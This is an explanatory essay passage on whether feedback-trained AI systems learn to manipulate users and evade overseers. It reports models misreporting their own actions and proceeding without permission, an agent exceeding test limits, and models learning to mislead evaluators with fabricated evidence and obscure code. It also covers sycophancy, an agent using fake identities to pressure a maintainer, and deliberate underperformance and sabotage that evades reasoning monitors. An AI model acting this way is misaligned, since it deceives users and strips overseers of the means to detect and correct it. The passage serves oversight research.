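*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot made people judge wrongdoing more leniently or more harshly, depending on the chatbot's aim. The effects grew over at least two weeks, and people were largely unaware of them. Such a change in moral judgment is closer to a change in preferences than a new opinion about one policy would be. However, two weeks is still short, and the effects on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoing were less consistent.

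In all these studies, the researchers chose what the model should argue for. A system with an incentive to change users' preferences would have to learn on its own which changes increase its reward. None of the experiments measured whether people whose views had changed then used the system more, rated it more highly or became easier to please.

### Repeated contact

A few studies have followed people through several conversations. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people's agreement with an AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed at about 7%. People may have learned to defer to the AI, but its replies also changed over the month, so better arguments may explain some of the rise.

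In the DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked a model for relationship advice every day for five days. Repeated contact did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the model seemed to them. Familiarity may therefore give a system influence that a one-off experiment would not detect.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closest to measuring a change in users that would benefit a system rewarded for engagement. The researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems of their choice with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Sycophantic AI made contact with other people less satisfying, and someone who enjoys their friends less has more reason to go back to the chatbot. The result shows that there may be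 changes in users that increase engagement. But the researchers chose to make the AI sycophantic, so the study doesn't show that training for engagement would produce such a change.

Data on longer relationships are only starting to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026), for instance, covers 770 Italian adults over four rounds of persuasive conversations.

### Saturation, resistance and rival messages

Some researchers doubt that these results will carry over to ordinary life. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do, because most people pay little attention to political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to achieve. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total influence also depends on how many people see it. Participants in the experiments were paid, and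 few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes on arguments about housing policy.

There may also be a limit to how far people can be persuaded. Psychological theories support this view, and it fits the slow gains in persuasiveness from scaling models. Repeating a message can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less willing to support action, while those who trusted it became more willing.

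People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in which a short general warning reduced the effect of persuasive chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them also made it less persuasive. But knowing only that a machine wrote a message seems not to help, as the title of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) states. The protection comes from knowing that the system is trying to change their minds, and an assistant that had learned to influence its users as a side effect of training would carry no such warning.

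Finally, these experiments included no competing persuader to argue the other side. A real campaign's AI would face its opponents' AI, and their effects might largely cancel out.

These objections apply most strongly to political campaigns, which have to win attention and face organised opponents. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuading one costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, which is a saving but not a transformative one. The company behind a popular assistant already has an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Its users return by choice, and no rival is present in the conversation. But they usually come for help with something else, and a model that kept changing the subject would annoy them, so its influence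 would have to fit into the help they asked for. The experiments on assigned political topics did not test this kind of influence.

### What changes in the break-even calculation

In the earlier calculation, influence takes *k* steps, lowers reward by *c* at each of those steps, and then raises it by *g* at every later step. The experiments help most in estimating *k*. Models shifted policy opinions by around ten points in six or seven exchanges, so *k* can be small if a change of that size matters.

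They also suggest that *c* may be low. In the 2025 study, people could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, and participants in the donation experiment enjoyed talking to the AI more than to the canvassers. So persuasion doesn't necessarily drive people away, at least when they are paid to take part.

We can infer little about *g* from the evidence. A ten-point change of opinion benefits a system only if it leads to more clicks, better ratings or longer use, and nobody measured whether it does.

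The findings on durability require a change to the formula itself, which assumed that the gain lasts for ever. Suppose instead that it shrinks by a fraction *d* at every step. The total gain can then never exceed *g*/*d*, however long the horizon, so influence can pay only if

*g*/*d* > *kc*.

With the earlier values of *k* = 10, *c* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, the system gives up 1 unit of reward to exert influence. If the gain fades by 10% per step, it is worth at most 2, so influence is worthwhile over a long enough horizon. If the gain fades by 25% per step, it is worth at most 0.8, so influence is not worthwhile over any horizon. A system that needs only two steps gives up 0.2 and has a net gain in both cases, so speed matters even more when the gain fades.

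An effect that falls to 40% of its initial strength in a month fades by about 3% a day, or 3% between conversations for someone who talks to a chatbot daily. If it kept fading at that rate, its total value would equal about 33 days at full strength. The loss would hardly affect a system trained on a week of later behaviour. A system trained on years of behaviour would still gain only about 33 days' worth from a single conversation, and would have to renew its influence to keep the benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future experiments whether renewal builds on the earlier effect or meets growing resistance.

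## Whether overseers detect manipulation and correct it

Even a very persuasive system gains nothing from influencing people if overseers reliably catch it. The break-even formula treats the chance of detection, *q*, as fixed. But many systems learn from the judgements of the same people who are supposed to detect manipulation, so training can lower *q*.

### When training targets the judge

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. Reviewers approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. Training can raise approval to 70% by teaching the model to answer 75% of the questions correctly. It can also leave accuracy unchanged and make the wrong answers convincing enough that reviewers approve 60% of them, which raises overall approval to 70% too. The reward is the same in both cases, and on hard questions the model may learn to sound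 right more easily than it learns to answer correctly.

A recommender can likewise either satisfy its users' preferences or change them. With paid annotators or MONA, a system can still gain by swaying the annotator or approver.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody encourages a model to deceive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a difficult problem.

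The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. They had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from ratings of arguments about similar passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table's last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

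| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the first reward used for the reading task, evaluators' judgments became less accurate than random guessing.

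The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so less effort does not explain the errors they missed.

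When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Evaluators in the first reading experiment caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. These rates can serve as *q* in the break-even formula for the earlier example, where influence needs two steps and the penalty is 10. Influence is then worthwhile only over horizons longer than about 32 steps at the 59% rate, and about 20 steps at the 35% rate. Wrong answers aren't attempts to change someone's preferences, so these numbers only illustrate how much protection is lost when training makes evaluators worse at detection.

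Probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, did not help either. One built by other researchers had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but when Wen and colleagues used a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than chance. A probe that detects deception planted by researchers may therefore miss deception that emerges from ordinary training.

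This early result came from small models. The reading model was based on Llama-2-7B, which as released could process at most 4,096 tokens at once, while the passages averaged about 5,000. If the whole passage often did not fit, the model had little chance of improving by answering correctly, which would have made persuasion the easier way to gain approval. The evaluators also had little time and no AI tools. The experiment shows that training on approval can make evaluators worse at judging answers, but the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

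Every question had a correct answer, unlike questions about people's preferences, so the researchers could also tell when a model had fooled the evaluators.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Seven months later, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model had a related fault. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

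The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

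- Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI mainly used its tests for deception to track progress.
- In live tests, known as A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
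- Expert testers chatted with the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone.

OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The live test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that exploited users' liking for agreement would do well in both training and the test. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of faults together miss only 4%, but they may still miss nearly 20% if both rely on the same judgement. The testers' impressions were more independent of the reward and were the only part of the review that revealed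 the problem.

OpenAI corrected the model much faster than most consumer products would be corrected. It monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The sycophantic model was fully available for two days before the first correction and was gone about four days after its full release.

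This episode is evidence for both sides. Supporters of containment can point out that OpenAI recognised the fault, withdrew the model and explained what had happened. But anyone could see the fault in a single reply, and enough people complained for the company to notice within days. Overseers would find it much harder to notice a model that influenced people subtly over months. Restoring the old model also doesn't undo the updated model's effects on people, and OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts whether anyone had acted on the updated model's advice.

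OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems such as deception block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and live tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret. But it also lengthens the horizon, which made converting Bob worthwhile in the earlier example. Long-term satisfaction is a safer reward if developers also check whether a model has increased it by changing what satisfies people.

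Developers now test for sycophancy more often, but they have not solved it. *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (БНТ Новини, 2026), a Bulgarian broadcaster's article on flattering chatbots, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all measure sycophancy. Google's newest Gemini model still falls short of the score that Google treats as a sign of a well-balanced system.

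### What overseers caught in 2026

Overseers have since faced harder cases from more capable systems. In the best documented cases from 2026, agents manipulated people or concealed things from them while trying to finish a task. These cases show how well people notice deception, but they don't show a system changing people's preferences to earn more reward.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

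The maintainer was in effect an overseer, and the agent responded to oversight by trying to manipulate them. The attempt failed because someone was careful. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

AISI's own monitoring was less effective than the maintainer. Across 122 test runs with seven models, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions, which took place in 10 runs between July 25 and 28. The security team discovered them on July 28, when its general monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. Once staff understood the problem, they stopped all the runs within an hour. As with GPT-4o, overseers took days to notice the behaviour but acted quickly once they had.

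The incident does not show how often agents would do this in normal use. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits, but others broke those limits even though they had everything they needed to solve it. The agents had no specific instruction not to deceive people. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of a test.

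In a more encouraging case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

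By scrapping the release, OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. Training a model to persist when it meets obstacles may also teach it to persist when a person is the obstacle.

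This case is limited evidence about manipulation in general, for two reasons. The deception concerned the model's own actions, which testers can check against a record, but they have no comparable record of how a conversation changed what a user wanted. Tests before release also miss harm that happens during development, and Mint notes that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company never planned to release.

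Overseers also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, since it may reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this check has become less reliable. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected.

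OpenAI nevertheless rates the model as better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The company also found no sign that the model was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The evasion occurred largely in tests that included instructions to evade.

A fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has also become less reliable. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and monitors catch 80% of cases, so they flag 1.6% of tasks. A newer model flagged on 0.8% of tasks might misbehave half as often, or it might misbehave just as often while monitors catch only 40% of cases. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but flag counts alone can't show which is correct. Developers need some tests in which they already know what the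 model did, so that they can measure how much misbehaviour the monitors miss.

### Influence spread over many conversations

All of these cases involved something an overseer could find in a single exchange or task, such as a false identity or an inaccurate report. Slow influence may leave no such evidence in any single exchange. An assistant could gradually make someone more dependent on it by mentioning their friends' faults a little more often than their merits. Each remark might be true and reasonable, so a reviewer who read only one conversation would have no grounds to object.

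The judge models that Williams and colleagues used to filter conversations missed subtle nudging even within two turns. Tests that cover only one reply can also miss behaviour that appears as soon as a user responds. The Bulgarian article describes a German study in which researchers asked chatbots 192 questions from people defending their manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. The chatbots objected about nine times out of ten, but the researchers tested only one answer to each question, and the models were at least a year old.

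In a University College London study for UNESCO, chatbots answered simple questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing correct answers, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. When a model gave in, it did so at the first mild objection in eight out of ten cases, so adding a single turn to a test would catch most of this behaviour. But no transcript of reasonable length would contain influence that takes months.

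Overseers would have to track users over time as well as read the AI's replies, because an effect that is hard to detect after one conversation can accumulate. Suppose each daily conversation moves a user by half a point on a 100-point scale, and 3% of the accumulated effect fades between conversations, as the persuasion experiments suggested it might. After 75 conversations, the user has moved by about 15 points. If people's positions have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one conversation, but only about 45 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect of 75.

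Long studies can therefore use few participants if the influence affects everyone. If it affects only the most vulnerable 2% of users, as it did with one of the simulated chatbots, the average change across all users is 0.3 points, and each group would need about 109,000 people. Researchers would do better to identify potentially vulnerable people in advance and study them separately, although the model might target a trait that nobody had measured.

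The comparison suggested earlier, between assistants trained with and without users' ratings, would need several further features:

- Researchers would have to measure what people want before they start using the assistant, because long-standing users may already have changed.
- They would need to keep in touch with people who stop using it. Otherwise the remaining users might look more enthusiastic simply because the others had left.
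- They should measure some outcomes outside the chat, such as time spent with friends.
- The company would have to keep each version of the model unchanged for its group throughout the study.

The last requirement conflicts with how often companies update their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, so a six-month study could easily have covered several versions. A company could keep a small group of consenting users on an older version, but it would have to give them security fixes and decide what to do if that version turned out to be harmful.

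Overseers can also look for patterns across many users' conversations without following anyone over time. For example, an assistant that should encourage people to see their friends about as often as it encourages them to stay at home might favour staying at home 55% of the time. About 800 replies would usually reveal that bias. This works only if overseers know which pattern to look for and the assistant leans the same way with most people. An assistant that pushed different users in opposite directions could look balanced on average.

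### Safety frameworks and the law

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that call for extra precautions, treat manipulation mainly as something a person might use a model to do. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to the company's usage policies and rules for model behaviour.

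Neither approach would necessarily catch a model that learned to influence its users because its reward favoured it, since such a model might be no more persuasive than others and have no malicious user behind it. OpenAI's promise to let sycophancy and deception block a launch is more relevant, but it only covers behaviour that testers can find before release.

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that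 break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour, so a company could not escape it by showing that it never meant to change what its users do. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also mention harm that accumulates over time. But a regulator would still have to establish what people would have decided without the system. For slow influence, that means comparing similar users over months, and usually only the company that runs the assistant can make that comparison.
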